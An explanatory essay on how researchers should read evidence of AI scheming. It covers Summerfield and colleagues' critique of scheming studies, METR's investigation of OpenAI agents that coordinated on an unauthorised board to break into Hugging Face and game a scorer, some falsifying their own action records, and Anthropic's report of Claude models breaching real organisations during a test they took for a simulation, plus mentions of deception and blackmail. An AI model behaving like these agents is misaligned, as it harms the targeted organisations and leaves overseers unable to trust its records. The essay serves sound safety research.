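A chimp called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers admired such combinations but didn't work out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything that passed between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. In his best-known long "sentence", Nim used 16 signs to ask for an orange over and over. The researchers had misread the signs partly because they had ignored what the trainers were doing.

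Summerfield and colleagues see the same problem in a well-known story about GPT-4, which supposedly hired a TaskRabbit worker and falsely claimed to be blind to get him to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat this story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and had to do the browsing because the model couldn't.

They also say that many studies lack proper controls and a clear account of what would count as scheming. In some experiments, the prompt gives a model a goal to achieve at all costs and then tells it to shut down. They think this is formally equivalent to instructing a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. Nobody would worry if the model sometimes recommended one dessert and sometimes the other, but it sounds alarming if a model sometimes avoids shutting down. A reader who finds "I must protect my goal"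 in a model's trace should therefore know whether the experimenters had just told the model to protect it.

One scenario they criticize is Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which Anthropic closed off every other way to prevent the replacement. These critics say this makes it hard to tell how often a model would resort to blackmail in practice. Anthropic's paper partly answers this. It describes the scenario as contrived and explains that leaving models only one harmful option made their rates easier to compare. It also includes the controls without a threat or a conflict, which show that models don't simply blackmail people whenever they can, but don't rule out that a model treated the story as a hint about what it was supposed to do.

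Summerfield and colleagues also consider the objection that a single example is enough if the worst case would be catastrophic. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and that we have to see whether it keeps happening. Another objection is that models openly describe their scheming in their traces. They accept that this is suggestive, but point out that traces reflect only part of what produces an answer. They concede that their analogy to chimps fails in one respect, because AI systems are improving quickly and chimps weren't. They add that it may sometimes be right to publish a warning before all the controls are finished.

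### Who was PHASEONE?

By July 2026, researchers had to interpret models' reasons for attacking real companies as well as fictional ones. That month, during an evaluation of their hacking ability, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

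The agents' words alone were not enough to understand them, because the agents gave some words meanings they don't have in ordinary English. The evaluation asked each agent to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. The agents described the scorer as "causal" because they expected it to check *how* they had obtained the flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag by some other route, since they thought the scorer would disqualify that agent.

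In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about "no consumer". It meant that the program discarded the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit, so the task was impossible. METR noticed that other agents seemed to understand messages like this immediately, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators, however, initially thought that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. They never worked out what some other phrases meant.

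To decide why the agents had joined the attack, METR used AI systems to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
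| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not steal the answers.

The agents' motivating reason for the attack was to fool a scorer that didn't exist. They had read a paper about the evaluation and inferred that something would examine their transcripts, but OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, and METR thinks they could have got a perfect score by submitting them. Someone who had only the transcripts might also have believed in the strict scorer, and someone who knew only how OpenAI scored the tasks would have had trouble understanding why the agents went to so much effort.

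It is also unclear how far the agents were following instructions. METR found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." That looks like a choice to break the rules, but METR also says that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and one researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to test this kind of alternative explanation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, but that was outside the scope of this one.

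One word could affect how bad an agent's intentions seemed. An agent described one method as "less suspicious" than another, which sounds like an attempt to deceive a person. The AI system's analysis of the transcript attributed the phrase to concern about software that rejected malicious-looking content. METR reported that claim without endorsing it, with good reason. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Agents had also falsified some records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small tests of such falsification, but it means that an investigator can't always check an agent's reasons against the record of what it did.

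### A simulation that wasn't

Now suppose the engineers connect the model to the plant's real valve but tell it that it is in the simulator. It opens the valve and writes, "I opened it to see what would happen." The sentence may be true and faithful. An investigator who didn't know what the engineers had told the model would probably think the model was reckless, though it may have believed it was running a harmless experiment.

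Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding with the company running the tests.

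In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company in four runs, and in two of them wrongly concluded that Anthropic had included it in the test on purpose. The State of AI reports that another model, Mythos 5, took a system date of 2026 as proof that its environment was staged, although the date was correct. The model also interpreted real security scanners responding to its actions as scripted characters.

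Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that "the models did what their evaluation asked", in most cases with a false belief about whether the environment was real. An investigator couldn't have reached that conclusion from the models' reasoning alone. She would have needed the prompt to understand why a model would expect a company it found online to be part of an exercise. She would also have needed to know about the internet connection, because without it the transcript would look like a successful exercise rather than a break-in.

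Still, a model could write that a company must be part of the exercise just as an excuse to carry on. Researchers could test this by repeating the run while stating clearly that the company is real and off limits. The mistake probably explains what the model did the first time if it now stops, but probably not if it finds another excuse. Help Net Security also reports that the Opus 4.7 incident was the only one in which a model continued after deciding that it was probably in a real environment, so a false belief can't excuse everything that happened there.

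The remaining model, an unreleased research model, stopped when it recognised that it had reached a real system, but in the blackmail experiment Claude Opus 4 did *more* harm when it wrote that the situation was real. These results are compatible because the models had different permissions. A model is supposed to break into computers in a hacking exercise, so discovering that the target is real is a reason to stop. Nobody had given Alex permission to blackmail anyone, and a model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may behave better for that reason. So "this is real" could be reassuring in one transcript and worrying in another, even if it means the same thing in both.
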